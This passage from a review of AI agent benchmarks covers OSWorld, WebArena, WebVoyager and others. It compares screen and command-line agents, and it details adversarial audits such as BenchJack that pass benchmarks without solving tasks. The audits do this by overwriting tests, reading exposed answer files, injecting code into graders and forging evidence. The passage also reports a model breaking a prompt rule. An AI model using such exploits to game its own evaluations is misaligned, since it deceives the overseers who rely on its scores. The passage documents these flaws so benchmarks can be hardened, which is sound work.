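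The tasks were also revised in July 2025, after about ten people at XLANG Lab spent around two months on roughly 300 reported problems. Many of the fixes made the checkers accept more solutions. One task asks for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, which have an empty line between them. XLANG Lab decided that either double-spacing the empty line or leaving it alone was correct. Another task asks the agent to join two data files but doesn't specify what to do with the second header row, so the checker now has to accept every sensible choice.

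Such repairs make the benchmark fairer, but they can raise scores even if the agents haven't improved. XLANG Lab says it mainly changed the checkers and edited instructions only when it had to, but Epoch AI found that the revision had updated most of the instructions and that another 10% had changed since then.

Tasks on live websites can change without anyone editing them. The checker for the New York hotel task looks for elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page structure, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible to pass. In a study published the same month as the revision, Zhu and colleagues found that such changes had already broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks they examined. They estimate that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, an open-source agent, by 28 percentage points across the 46 tasks. Since 13 of 46 is 28%, the estimate is right only if the agent would otherwise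 have passed all 13.

### Credit for doing nothing

Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks, including OSWorld. Seven had problems with task validity (whether passing requires the intended ability), and seven had problems with outcome validity (whether the grade is correct). All ten had gaps in how they reported their results. Where the checklist indicated a weakness, the researchers designed an experiment to measure its effect, in some cases using deliberately useless agents.

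| Benchmark | Weakness | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | On impossible requests, leaving the database unchanged is enough | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| τ-bench, retail tasks | The same | An agent that does nothing scores 6% |
| WebArena | The grader accepts padded answers and some empty ones | Scores 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | Correctness 31 points too high |
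| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests | 100% without solving a task |

On τ-bench, a second useless agent printed all the data it could find and scored slightly higher than the silent one, with 40% on airline tasks and 9.6% on retail tasks. It gained the extra points because some graders only check whether the reply contains a required piece of text.

These figures are floors, not estimates of how much every score is inflated. A good agent may earn its points on the same tasks legitimately, by looking up the ticket, reading the rules and refusing for the right reason. The 38% means only that a score near that level is no evidence of skill.

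OSWorld has a smaller version of the same problem. An agent that does nothing scores zero, but one that declared every task infeasible at its first step would pass the 8% of tasks that really are infeasible. Zhu and colleagues point out that the original OSWorld paper gave no result for any trivial agent.

SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, stores its tests in a password-protected archive that the agent can reach. The password stops the agent from reading the tests, but not from listing the files in the archive or replacing them, so an agent can swap each test for one that always passes. Zhu and colleagues demonstrated that this works, but their demonstration is not evidence that any agent on the leaderboard had done it.

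WebArena's grading accepts some answers it should reject. One task is to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the language model used as the judge accepted it. The same judge also accepted an empty reply on questions that have no answer.

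*WebChoreArena* (2025) looked for undeserved failures instead, by reviewing the 229 WebArena tasks, out of 684, that three different agents had all failed. About 134 had a faulty answer, an unclear description or a grading problem. That is 20% of the 684, so even a perfect agent might score only about 80%. The true number of faulty tasks is probably higher, because the review left out every task that at least one agent had passed, and any undeserved passes would be among those.

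Other groups have repaired WebArena. *Surfer 2* (2025) reports correcting wrong labels in 71 tasks. *WebArena Verified* reviewed all 812 tasks, clarified instructions and replaced the search for matching text with stricter comparisons. According to ServiceNow's documentation for it, agents must now state what kind of operation they performed and how it ended, with codes such as "not found" or "permission denied", so an empty reply no longer fits the format.

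### How far a search engine gets

WebVoyager is a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon, GitHub and Google Flights. By early 2025, several companies were advertising agents with WebVoyager success rates as high as 90%. OpenAI reported 87% for Operator, its browsing agent.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) noticed in *An Illusion of Progress?* that many WebVoyager tasks required little navigation. To measure this, they built an agent that can only write a Google query, open one of the results and check whether the answer is there. They ran it on 100 tasks spread across the benchmark's websites and judged the results by hand. The agent solved 51% of the tasks. With a sample of that size, the figure for the whole benchmark could be about ten points higher or lower, but roughly half of WebVoyager evidently doesn't test whether an agent can navigate a site.

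Xue and colleagues then made a replacement, Online-Mind2Web. They first checked 650 tasks from an older collection, Mind2Web, and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions. The new benchmark has 300 tasks on 136 websites. Some of the tasks come from older collections, and others are rewritten or new. The simple search agent solved 22% of a sample of 100 tasks. It solved nearly half of the easy tasks, which take a person at most five steps, but only 3% of the hard ones, which take eleven or more.

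The researchers tested six agents on the full set, told them not to use Google Search, and had at least two people grade each run.

| Agent | Success on Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% |

Three of the newer agents did no better than SeeAct, which dates from early 2024. One of them was Browser Use, whose makers had reported a WebVoyager score close to 90%. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later ran 22 combinations of model and harness on the test, and the best, SeeAct with GPT-5, scored only 42.3%.

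Shortcuts do not explain the whole gap between the two benchmarks. Online-Mind2Web also has harder tasks and more varied websites, and people graded its runs. Browser Use's WebVoyager score came from an automatic grader that often marked failed runs as successes when the agent reported success.

*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026), a later study that stayed closer to the original tasks, had two people independently read all 643. More than 75 contained fixed dates, many already past. Some used the word "book" when the writer only wanted the agent to find a hotel. The problem most relevant to shortcuts was that the tasks did not require agents to stay on the intended website. An agent asked for a vegetarian lasagna recipe started on a recipe site, but if it got stuck there, it could use a search engine or any other site.

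Akkil and colleagues produced a revised set of 535 tasks. Each task names the website the agent must use, and the agent fails if it finishes the task elsewhere. Operator scored 68.6% on this set, about 18 points below OpenAI's figure. Its scores ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site. The lower average doesn't show the effect of the website rule alone, because the researchers also removed easy tasks, added new ones and used human graders.

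They judged that about 15% of the original tasks were too easy because they asked for well-known facts that a model might remember or find with a simple search, such as the world record for the men's 100 metres. That is much lower than the 51% that Xue and colleagues' search agent solved. The two figures measure slightly different things, since that agent could also open a search result and read the page. People reading the tasks probably underestimate how often this works, because a task can look as if it requires several menus and filters on a shopping or recipe site when a search engine links directly to the page with the answer.

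Epoch AI's 45% for OSWorld appears too low for a similar reason. Readers can count only the routes they think of, and agents sometimes find others. Running a deliberately limited agent, such as one that can only search or one that does nothing, takes little effort and can reveal some of the routes that readers miss.

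## Experiments that change only the interface

Epoch AI judged that a terminal or a script could do much of the work in about 45% of OSWorld's tasks. Researchers can test this kind of judgement by giving the same tasks to an agent that uses only the screen and to one that uses only text commands, then comparing their scores. If the text-command agent does equally well, passing those tasks is weak evidence of skill with menus and a mouse.

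A clean comparison requires both agents to have the same model, instructions, starting files and checker. Few experiments meet all these conditions, and their results appear to conflict. On OSWorld, one experiment found that the two kinds of agent performed equally well, while another found that command-line agents scored about 25 points lower.

### OSWorld without the screen

WeaveBench (Li et al.) compares two GPT-5.5 agents on OSWorld. One received screenshots and used the mouse and keyboard. The other ran in OpenClaw, an open-source harness for coding agents, and never received an image. It had a shell, could write code, and controlled the browser through an automation interface instead of clicking. Both agents used the same reasoning setting, virtual machines and task wording, and their prompts differed only in the description of the tools. The comparison excludes the eight tasks that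 need account credentials.

The command-line agent, which never saw the screen, passed 79.1% of the tasks, and the screen agent passed 77.3%. The difference is six or seven tasks out of about 361, which is too small to rank them. The command-line agent took about half as many steps, 14.3 per task against 29.0, because one command can change a whole file, while a screen agent looks at a new screenshot after each action. The step counts are only roughly comparable, since one is the number of model calls and the other is the number of turns of looking and acting.

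| Application | Command line | Screen | Steps, command line | Steps, screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIMP | 57.7% | 42.3% | 17.9 | 24.7 |
| VS Code | 82.6% | 72.7% | 7.0 | 13.8 |
| LibreOffice Impress | 89.4% | 82.6% | 12.1 | 27.7 |
| VLC | 76.5% | 70.6% | 12.0 | 13.3 |
| Chrome | 72.5% | 70.2% | 24.2 | 28.2 |
| LibreOffice Calc | 91.5% | 89.4% | 9.8 | 30.3 |
| Operating system | 70.8% | 69.6% | 6.6 | 10.6 |
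| Several applications | 79.2% | 83.7% | 16.4 | 42.3 |
| Thunderbird | 73.3% | 78.6% | 19.7 | 27.9 |
| LibreOffice Writer | 78.3% | 87.0% | 11.3 | 27.6 |

The command-line agent had its largest lead over the screen agent in GIMP, an image editor, perhaps because many image edits are simple operations on a file. That lead amounts to four tasks out of 26, and the other gaps are smaller. In Thunderbird, the percentages are consistent with each agent passing 11 tasks, out of 15 for one and 14 for the other. The table is better evidence that the two agents performed similarly in almost every program than that either suits a particular one.

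For this comparison, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge whether each agent had achieved what the user wanted, instead of using OSWorld's own checkers. Some of those checkers inspect the state of a program's window, which a command-line agent may never use. The checker for the unsent email, for example, could fail an agent that had stored a correct draft without opening a window. GPT-5.5 had the official success criteria, the trajectory and read-only access to the virtual machine, where it could open files and compare images.

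This changed verdicts in both directions. The judge passed some LibreOffice and multi-application work that the official scripts had failed, and it rejected some GIMP work that the scripts had passed even though the agent had left the picture unchanged or faked the result. The researchers reviewed the judge's reasoning for both agents by hand, looking especially for faked images and for passes that rested on the agent's word, and found neither.

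They did find one bias in the judge. On infeasible tasks, which make up about 8% of the benchmark, the judge could overlook a refusal that the screen agent expressed only visually. This bias alone could account for the 1.8-point gap.

*Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026), a blog post from a month earlier, reports much lower scores for command-line agents. The tests covered two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. Each ran inside the OSWorld-Verified virtual machine and received the task text directly, with no special guidance on controlling the screen.

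| Model | As a screen agent | As a coding agent, official checker | As a coding agent, after an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 54.0% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 49.9% | 68.5% |

The audit removed nearly three quarters of Codex's deficit and about two thirds of Claude Code's. The main text of the post gives the audited totals but not the audit's rules, so it is unclear how lenient the audit was. The screen agents' scores were not audited. An audit might have raised them too, because a faulty checker can fail correct work from any agent.

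Still, the official scripts evidently account for much of the disagreement with Li and colleagues. Even after the audit, Codex scored seven points below the 79.1% that GPT-5.5 reached in OpenClaw. The harness, the prompt and the grading rules all differed, and neither experiment shows how much each mattered.

### Working with prepared commands

The OSWorld experiments let the command-line agents write any code, so their scores partly reflect general programming ability. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead tested how well an agent does when it is allowed to operate an application only through commands prepared for it.

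Those commands came from CLI-Anything, a University of Hong Kong project that gives desktop programs a command line. *CLI-Anything* (Yang, Fan and Huang, 2026) describes how to build one. The builder first identifies the engine that does the work behind the windows and menus, the program's project file format, and any functions that other software can call, then writes commands for whole operations, such as adding a shape to a diagram or a track to a recording.

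The real application still produces the final result. The commands for GIMP, for instance, run GIMP without a window and raise an error if the expected file doesn't appear. An instruction file for the agent lists the commands and describes how to use them. The commands and instructions together are called a skill.

Yang and colleagues write the arrangement as H = (*S*, *C*, *I*, *R*, *V*, *D*). *S* is the saved state, including the project and its undo history, and *C* is the set of commands. *I* covers ways to inspect the state, *R* is rendering or export by the real program, *V* is the tests of the output, and *D* is the information an agent needs to find and install the package. The scheme can fail if any of the central parts is missing. The agent may still need the screen if a program does not expose its state, has no callable operations, cannot render without a window, or produces a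 result visible only in pixels.

Zhou and colleagues assembled 440 tasks in 18 applications. They started from the benchmark in *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) and kept applications that had CLI-Anything skills. The original instructions often told the agent which menu to open, so Zhou and colleagues rewrote them to describe only the desired outcome. They also dropped tasks that depended on one interface and added others to balance the set. Both kinds of agent received the same instruction and starting state, and the same script checked the final state. An agent passed a task only if every check succeeded.

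| Model | Screen | Prepared commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 48.2% |

The paper's main comparison is between the best screen agent, which scored 59.1%, and the best command-line agent, which scored 48.2%. But the two agents used different models, and the command-line agent had the newer one. For the three models tested with both interfaces, the screen agent led by 24 to 35 points. The command-line versions also ran in different harnesses (Codex and Claude Code), so even these gaps are not purely effects of the interface.

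The best agents' results varied a lot by type of work. GPT-5.5 using prepared commands passed all 19 tasks in the game engine Godot, while GPT-5.4 using the screen passed 84%. GPT-5.5 also did better in 3D design (67% to 47%). GPT-5.4 did better on web tasks (88% to 35%, though there were only 17 tasks) and in graphics debugging (51% to 10%).

A task that looks visual may still suit commands. One such task was to draw a four-page diagram of a software system in draw.io, with named pages, labelled boxes and connecting lines. Every command-line agent passed, because the skill had commands for each of those elements. Every screen agent failed, and in the recorded attempts they ran out of steps with much of the diagram missing. The opposite happened on a task to add four chapter labels to an audio recording in Audacity. The screen agents used Audacity's label tool, while the command-line agents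 had no reliable command for creating labels in the project file.

### Limits set by prompt

Zhou and colleagues used prompts to keep the interfaces separate. Screen agents could send only mouse and keyboard actions, and were instructed in the prompt not to open a terminal on the desktop or a scripting console inside an application.

The command-line agents had an ordinary shell. Their prompt allowed them to use it to find and run skills and to look at files, but forbade them to change the task's files with Python, text-editing commands or similar tools. If a task couldn't be done with the skills, the agent was supposed to declare it infeasible.

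A model can break a rule like this, as GPT-5.5 did in WeaveBench's document task. If a command-line agent broke the rule in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, its score would overstate what the skills can do. Technical limits, such as letting only the skills write to the task's files, would give firmer evidence.

Obeying the rule can also keep an agent from finishing a task. In one task, the agent had to change the labels of four objects in a file from the design program FreeCAD. The skill crashed because it tried to read the file as if it were in its own format. The agent found no other permitted command and reported the task as infeasible, although an agent free to write code might have found another way. The result is fair for a test of the skills, but it is weak evidence of how a coding agent would do in ordinary use.

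### What repairing the commands achieved

Zhou and colleagues compared the skills with the checkers' code to find out how much of the deficit came from missing commands. They found that the skill could reliably produce the state the checker reads at only 37.6% of checkpoints. At the others, the skill lacked the operation, covered only part of it, or did not save the result where the checker reads it.

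They then had Codex with GPT-5.5 repair the skills, and people inspected each phase. For every application, a test used the repaired skill to produce the required files or settings and ran the real checkers on them. Coverage rose to 100%. With the repaired skills, GPT-5.5's score on the 440 tasks rose from 48.2% to 69.3%.

Zhou and colleagues call the new figure an upper bound because the repairs used information from the test itself. If a checker reads one entry in Audacity's settings file, for example, whoever repairs the skill can see this and write a command that sets exactly that entry. A developer without access to the checker would have to guess which of the program's many functions matter, and would miss some. The 69.3% therefore estimates how well this agent does when the skills cover everything the test requires. It doesn't show how well the repaired skills would work on new tasks,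 or whether anyone could build skills this complete without seeing the checkers.

Command-line agents could score higher than this figure, since the agent here still could not write its own code to change files, and a better model might use the same skills more successfully. GPT-5.5 failed to pick the right commands and combine them correctly on about three tasks in ten, even though the tests had shown that the commands could satisfy every checkpoint.

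The repairs helped most where the original skills were limited. In the note-taking and reference programs Obsidian and Zotero, the pass rate rose from 22% to 82%. It stayed at 35% on web tasks and fell from 47% to 42% on spreadsheets, a loss of two tasks out of 36. Zhou and colleagues conclude that missing commands explain a large part of the original gap, but not all of it. That seems right, although they never ran GPT-5.5 as a screen agent, so the gap for this model is unknown.

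They also gave the screen agent, GPT-5.4, written directions for 176 tasks, including which menus to open, what to enter in dialogs and when to save. The average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds, but the pass rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, or one more task. Not knowing the procedure had evidently slowed the agent more than it had caused failures.

### How the two kinds of agent fail

Zhou and colleagues also studied 80 randomly chosen failures by GPT-5.4 using the screen and 80 by GPT-5.5 using the original skills. They assigned each failure one main cause.

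On the command-line side, they attributed 94% of the failures to gaps or faults in the skills. The FreeCAD crash is a typical case. Other failures involved details that a graphical interface fills in automatically. In another FreeCAD task, the user wanted a new sphere labelled "Planet". When a person adds a sphere through the menu, FreeCAD names the object "Sphere" internally, and the person changes only the visible label. The agent used "Planet" for the internal name too, and all the checks on the sphere failed because they looked for an object called "Sphere". The user would probably have been satisfied with the result, so this failure is partly due to the checker.

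An agent may also guess wrongly about settings it cannot see. One task was to change Audacity's default sample format, but the skill had no command for preferences. The agent chose a plausible entry in the settings it could inspect. The actual preference was stored under a different name and did not change.

Screen agents failed mostly at carrying out procedures. In 61% of their failures, they did steps in the wrong order, missed a confirmation or stopped too early. In the other 39%, they could not find the right menu, tab or setting. Some also failed to check their work. In one Audacity task, GPT-5.4 created three labels at the right times, opened the export dialog and declared the task done, but the exported text file did not exist.

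Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two causes on the screen side overlap, because an agent that doesn't know the procedure often doesn't know which menu to look for. The 94% figure also depends heavily on the experiment's rules. An agent allowed to write code can often work around a missing command, so it would probably fail in other ways.

### Adding a second channel

Other experiments give an agent a second way to act instead of replacing the first. If the tasks need both ways of acting, the score should rise sharply. Li and colleagues made this comparison on WeaveBench and two older benchmarks, OSWorld-MCP (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) and MCPWorld (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Both older benchmarks offer agents tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a model to call functions in other software. *CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports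 a similar test with a command line on 244 OSWorld tasks.

| Test | Model | Best result with one channel | Both channels | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-MCP | Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.1% (screen) | 43.3% | 3.2 |
| MCPWorld | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.7% (screen) | 75.1% | 4.5 |
| OSWorld, 244 tasks | GPT-5.5 | 66.8% (screen) | 68.0% | 1.2 |
| WeaveBench | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.5% (command line) | 35.1% | 31.6 |

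The 3.2-point gain on OSWorld-MCP is for Claude Sonnet 4, the best single model in the test, with a limit of 50 steps. With the same limit, other models and agents gained between 0.9 and 13.9 points. Models that were poor at using the screen gained the most. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 13.3% to 27.2%, and OpenAI's o3 rose from 12.8% to 25.2%.

The OSWorld-MCP tools were also developed partly from the test tasks. Jia and colleagues had o3 write code for every OSWorld task and turned its 72 working solutions into tools. They added 192 tools from existing collections, then reviewers removed duplicates and tools that fitted only one task, leaving 158. These tools had a milder form of the advantage that Zhou and colleagues' repaired skills had, but the strongest models still gained little from them.

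MCPWorld's "screen-only" agent could also run shell commands, so the 4.5-point gain is what MCP tools add for an agent that already has a screen and a command line. The gain is nine of the 201 tasks, and seven of those nine were among the 45 longest. On tasks that take a person no more than about five steps, the agent scored 90% with or without the tools.

The same model scored 53.2% with only the MCP tools. Yan and colleagues attribute 48% of its failures to missing functions, the same weakness that Zhou and colleagues found in their skills. With the screen and shell but no MCP tools, 73% of the failures came from poor reasoning and 19% from the five-minute time limit, which penalises a slow interface.

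In a more tightly controlled experiment than most, Shi and colleagues kept the task text, setup and official OSWorld checkers the same but gave the agent an extra tool for running commands and one sentence with the input file's location. Models without special training gained only 0.8 to 3.3 points. GPT-5.5 improved slightly overall, but its success rate rose from 83% to 91% in Calc and fell from 54% to 42% in GIMP, a drop of only three tasks.

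Shi and colleagues found a much larger gain after training Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 4,923 successful runs that mixed screen actions with commands. With the screen alone, the trained model scored 23.4%, hardly more than the untrained version's 21.7%. With both channels, it scored 40.2%. A small gain from a second channel may therefore mean that the model hasn't learned to use the channel, rather than that the channel isn't useful. However, the training covered the same applications as the test, and most of the improvement disappeared in a version trained only on other applications. In Writer, for instance, success was 35% before training, 39% after training on other applications and 52% after training that included Writer.

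On WeaveBench, by contrast, no model that Li and colleagues tested scored above 1.8% with the screen alone or 3.5% with the command line alone. Much of the reason is that the benchmark includes only tasks that call for both. The screen-only scores were also low because the agent's screenshots filled the model's context window, the amount of material it can process at once, before the task ended. The agent might have got further with a harness that discarded old screenshots, so the results don't prove that nearly all the tasks are impossible from the screen.

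### Why the results differ

The checker's strictness matters most on OSWorld, where GPT-5.5 trailed as a coding agent when graded by the official scripts but caught up when a judge checked for the result the user wanted.

The freedom to write code also matters. GPT-5.5 passed 91.5% of spreadsheet tasks in Li and colleagues' experiment, where it could write Python, but only 47.2% with Zhou and colleagues' original skills. The tasks and graders also differed, so the ability to write code may not explain the whole gap. A test by Wei and colleagues also suggests that this ability matters. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 343 tasks from the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues later adapted. Their command-line agent, which had CLI-Anything skills and could also write its own shell commands and Python, scored only 6 points below the screen agent, compared with a 24-point gap for the same model under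 Zhou and colleagues' rules. It was also faster, taking 141 seconds per task against the screen agent's 622.

In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents control Android phones with shell commands sent through a developer tool, without screenshots or accessibility trees. On AndroidWorld, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 passed 71.8% of tasks, while the best screen agent they ran, GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, passed 69.3%. The gap was wider on the harder MobileWorld, where the scores were 51.9% and 43.2%. The models differed greatly in general ability, so these small leads don't show that commands are the better interface for a phone.

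With the help of a language model, Gu and colleagues also found command-line solutions for 103 of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks and 101 of the 117 MobileWorld tasks. Most tasks on these benchmarks, too, can therefore be passed without using the screen. Most of the remaining tasks involved images or sensors, such as copying figures from a photographed receipt or taking a picture.

The researchers then wrote 45 task templates for jobs that are awkward to do in phone apps, such as deleting every file of a certain type or listing the apps that are allowed to use the phone's location. The command-line agents passed 61% to 69% of these, and the screen agents 22% to 33%. The two kinds of agent had nearly tied on the earlier tasks, and changing the tasks gave the command-line agents a lead of at least 27 points.

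| Experiment | What the command-line agent could use | Grader | Screen | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, OSWorld, GPT-5.5 | Any code | Model judge | 77.3% | 79.1% |
| *Towards Universal Digital Agents*, GPT-5.5 | Any code | Official scripts | 78.7% | 54.0% |
| Wei and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Skills and any code | Scripts | 73.0% | 67.2% |
| Zhou and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Skills only | Scripts | 49.1% | 25.2% |
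| Gu and colleagues, AndroidWorld, different models | Any shell commands | Scripts | 69.3% | 71.8% |

The experiments are fairly strong evidence that an agent can do about as well on OSWorld without seeing the screen as with it, provided that it may write code and the grader accepts any legitimate way of reaching the result. An OSWorld score alone therefore cannot show that an agent is good with graphical interfaces. The evidence for ranking the two interfaces in general is much weaker, because the order changes with the tasks, the tools and the grader.

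These results also do not show that high-scoring screen agents, such as Claude Fable 5 in Yutori's copy of the official results, scored well because they used scripts. Even where an agent could use the command line, only its trajectories would show how often it did.

Benchmark designers can run the same kind of experiment on their own tasks by removing one channel at a time while keeping the model and checker fixed. If the score hardly changes, the tasks don't require that channel. A sharp fall is harder to interpret, because removing a channel can also expose a weakness in the harness, as happened with WeaveBench's overflowing screenshots. Even tasks designed to require both channels may not. Shi and colleagues made 160 such tasks, and GPT-5.5 got the best average score on them, 0.77 out of 1, using only commands. It never clicked on anything, though it still received screenshots and may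 have needed them.

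## Audits that search for weaknesses in the benchmark

In an adversarial audit, auditors look for weaknesses in a benchmark's checker and the machines around it by trying to get a high score without doing any of the tasks. Wang and colleagues at UC Berkeley built an audit tool called BenchJack and ran it on ten benchmarks in the spring of 2026. On nine of them, its score was near-perfect or almost as high, although it solved no tasks.

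### How BenchJack works

BenchJack directs a coding agent, Claude Code in these experiments, through three stages. First, the coding agent reads the benchmark's source code and maps how grading works. It looks for the scoring functions, the files that define the tasks, and every point where something the tested agent controls reaches the checker. If the checker reads a log file, for example, the map should show which programs can write to it.

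The agent then scans the code for known kinds of flaws. Simple search tools can find some of these, such as places where the checker runs text as code, but logic errors require closer reading. The agent records where each flaw is, how serious it is, and which tasks it affects.

In the last stage, the agent writes an exploit and runs it. A script that sends prepared replies replaces the AI model, so any points come from the benchmark's flaws and not from skill. Wang and colleagues set rules to keep the exploit close to a real test. The exploit must start the benchmark the official way, leave the benchmark's files unchanged before the run, and use only information and actions available to a model during the run. The agent revises the exploit until it can no longer raise the score.

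Even with these rules, BenchJack has a large advantage over a model taking the test because it designs the exploit using the benchmark's full source code. A model normally sees only the task and its working environment.

### Eight kinds of flaw

To decide what BenchJack should look for, Wang and colleagues reviewed reported cases of reward hacking and sorted their causes into eight classes.

| Flaw | What is wrong | Cure |
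|---|---|---|
| No isolation | The agent and the checker share a machine or a process, so the agent can change how the grading works | Run the checker somewhere the agent cannot reach |
| Answers within reach | The agent can find the reference answers in its files or online | Keep the answers off the agent's machine |
| Agent's text run as code | The checker executes text that the agent supplied | Read the text only as data |
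| Open judge prompt | A model acting as judge may mistake the agent's answer for grading instructions | Mark off the answer clearly and check the verdict with fixed rules |
| Weak text matching | An answer passes if it contains the expected words, whatever else it contains | Require a near-exact match for short answers |
| Gaps in the grading logic | Some cases, such as an error during grading, lead to a pass without a real check | Treat errors as failures |
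| Trust in the agent's output | The checker accepts logs, scores or files that the agent could have forged | Work out the result independently |
| Unneeded permissions | The agent has powers the task doesn't require, such as administrator rights | Grant only what the task needs |

They also wrote the Agent-Eval Checklist, 30 yes-or-no questions for designers to work through before releasing a benchmark. One of the easiest checks is to run a do-nothing agent, as Zhu and colleagues did. Another is to confirm that crashed tasks still count in the average, because leaving them out raises the score. The checklist also includes reading each scoring function and considering what would happen if the agent controlled its input.

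BenchJack reported 219 flaws across the ten benchmarks. The total is a poor measure of how easy the benchmarks are to cheat, because most of the flaws affect either one task or every task, and a single flaw that affects every task can do more damage than dozens that each affect one. Missing isolation, for instance, accounted for relatively few of the 219 flaws but often let an exploit pass nearly every task. The total also includes flaws that may be impossible to exploit on their own.

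### Terminal and coding tests

In the version of Terminal-Bench that Wang and colleagues audited, the harness copied the tests to the machine where the agent had worked and ran them there. An agent with administrator rights could alter the programs that the tests relied on. BenchJack's exploit used this weakness to pass all 241 tasks it ran. SkillsBench and FrontierSWE, two coding benchmarks, had the same arrangement. FrontierSWE also took its final score from a file in a folder the agent could write to.

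The solution is to copy the agent's finished files to a clean machine and test them there, using programs the agent has never had access to. For software repair, a clean machine is not enough, because the tests have to run the agent's code. On SWE-bench Verified, that code runs in the same process as the tests and can falsify the results log, as in the PyTest exploit. The program that decides whether a test passed should therefore run separately from the agent's code.

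In AgentBench, a collection of varied tasks, the checker for database tasks read the agent's list of answers with a Python function that can run any code. A function that accepts only plain data would have prevented this. The exploit passed all 300 database tasks and none of the other 603 tasks, so AgentBench was the only benchmark with a low exploit score.

MLE-bench tests agents on old contests from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. The answer files were hidden, but the test sets were repeatable splits of public Kaggle data, so an agent with internet access could recreate the splits and recover the answers. This exploit passed 74 of the 75 tasks. To prevent this, designers would need unpublished data, or at least data that an agent could not match to the public original.

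Models have much less success when they cannot read the checker. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on 1,968 tasks from five terminal benchmarks. They told the models to pass without solving the tasks but did not show them the checkers. Some runs solved the task anyway, so a model judge classified the 4,848 passing runs and labelled 75% as hacks. The researchers reviewed the first 49 affected tasks by hand and found no false positives.

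At least one hack succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, hacks succeeded on 13 of 89 tasks, compared with BenchJack's 100% on Terminal-Bench. BenchJack's result shows that someone who knows the code can write a script that passes every task, while Zhong and colleagues measured how often models found a weakness when told to look for one. Their 16% is a minimum for the share of weak tasks, since a better model or more attempts might find others. It does not estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary tests, where they are not asked to.

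One of the hacked tasks was to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. The checker got the list of available resolutions from a program on the agent's machine. Agents found three separate ways to produce the right list without a working display, so patching one would not have blocked the other two.

### Web tests

WebArena kept its reference answers in files on the computer that ran the browser, and the browser could open local files, so an agent could look up the answer to each task. Moving the answers elsewhere and blocking the browser from opening local files prevents this.

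The checker also matched text too loosely. For 335 of the 812 tasks, it checked only the text of the agent's answer, often just by looking for the expected words anywhere in it. If the right answer is a small number, a long reply that lists many numbers can pass. Zhu and colleagues had already warned in 2025 that an agent could pass this kind of check by listing the contents of a website.

BenchJack's exploit passed all 812 tasks, but part of this result is weak evidence about real agents. The script that replaced the tested model also replaced the judge, and returned "correct" when the checker requested a verdict. A real agent has no such control over the judge, although it could try to influence it through the text of its answer. For tasks that depended on the content of a web page, the exploit used a stand-in site that returned whatever would pass the check. The evidence is much stronger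 for tasks graded only on the text of the answer, because the exposed answer files were enough to pass them.

*WebArena Verified* (2025) replaces the original checks of text, pages and addresses with two kinds of evaluator, according to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026). One examines the agent's response, and the other examines the network traffic between the browser and the website. If the task is to submit a form, the traffic shows whether the browser sent it. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) adds that the evaluators are deterministic, so the same evidence always gets the same verdict.

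Checking browser traffic makes an evaluator harder to fool, but it also restricts which methods can pass. *Securing Web Agents* tests Baya, an agent that acts through a site's programming interface instead of clicking. Some of the new evaluators did not work with Baya, so the researchers went back to checking outcomes for some tasks.

### Desktop tests

OSWorld's design is safer than Terminal-Bench's in that the grading program runs outside the virtual machine where the agent works. However, the program grades the agent using files, settings and command output collected from inside the virtual machine, where the agent can change them.

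BenchJack's exploit for OSWorld combined three weaknesses:

- For about 300 tasks, the agent could produce just enough evidence to satisfy the checker without doing the underlying work.
- For the 30 impossible tasks, declaring the task infeasible was enough to pass. The checker didn't ask for a reason.
- In one task, the grading program ran a desktop setting from the virtual machine as code. An agent could use this to run its own commands on the grading computer and change the scores of all the other tasks.

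Together, these weaknesses let the exploit pass all 369 tasks. The last weakness is the easiest to fix, by reading the setting as data. Forged evidence is harder to prevent, because a desktop agent has to be able to create files and change settings. The checker can require more than a bare minimum result, compare several pieces of evidence, or inspect the trajectory to see how the agent produced the evidence.

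Wang and colleagues count all of these routes as hacks, but an agent that writes a correct file by script has not forged anything. The figure of about 300 tasks shows how much OSWorld's scoring depends on evidence the agent controls, not how many tasks an agent could pass honestly by script.

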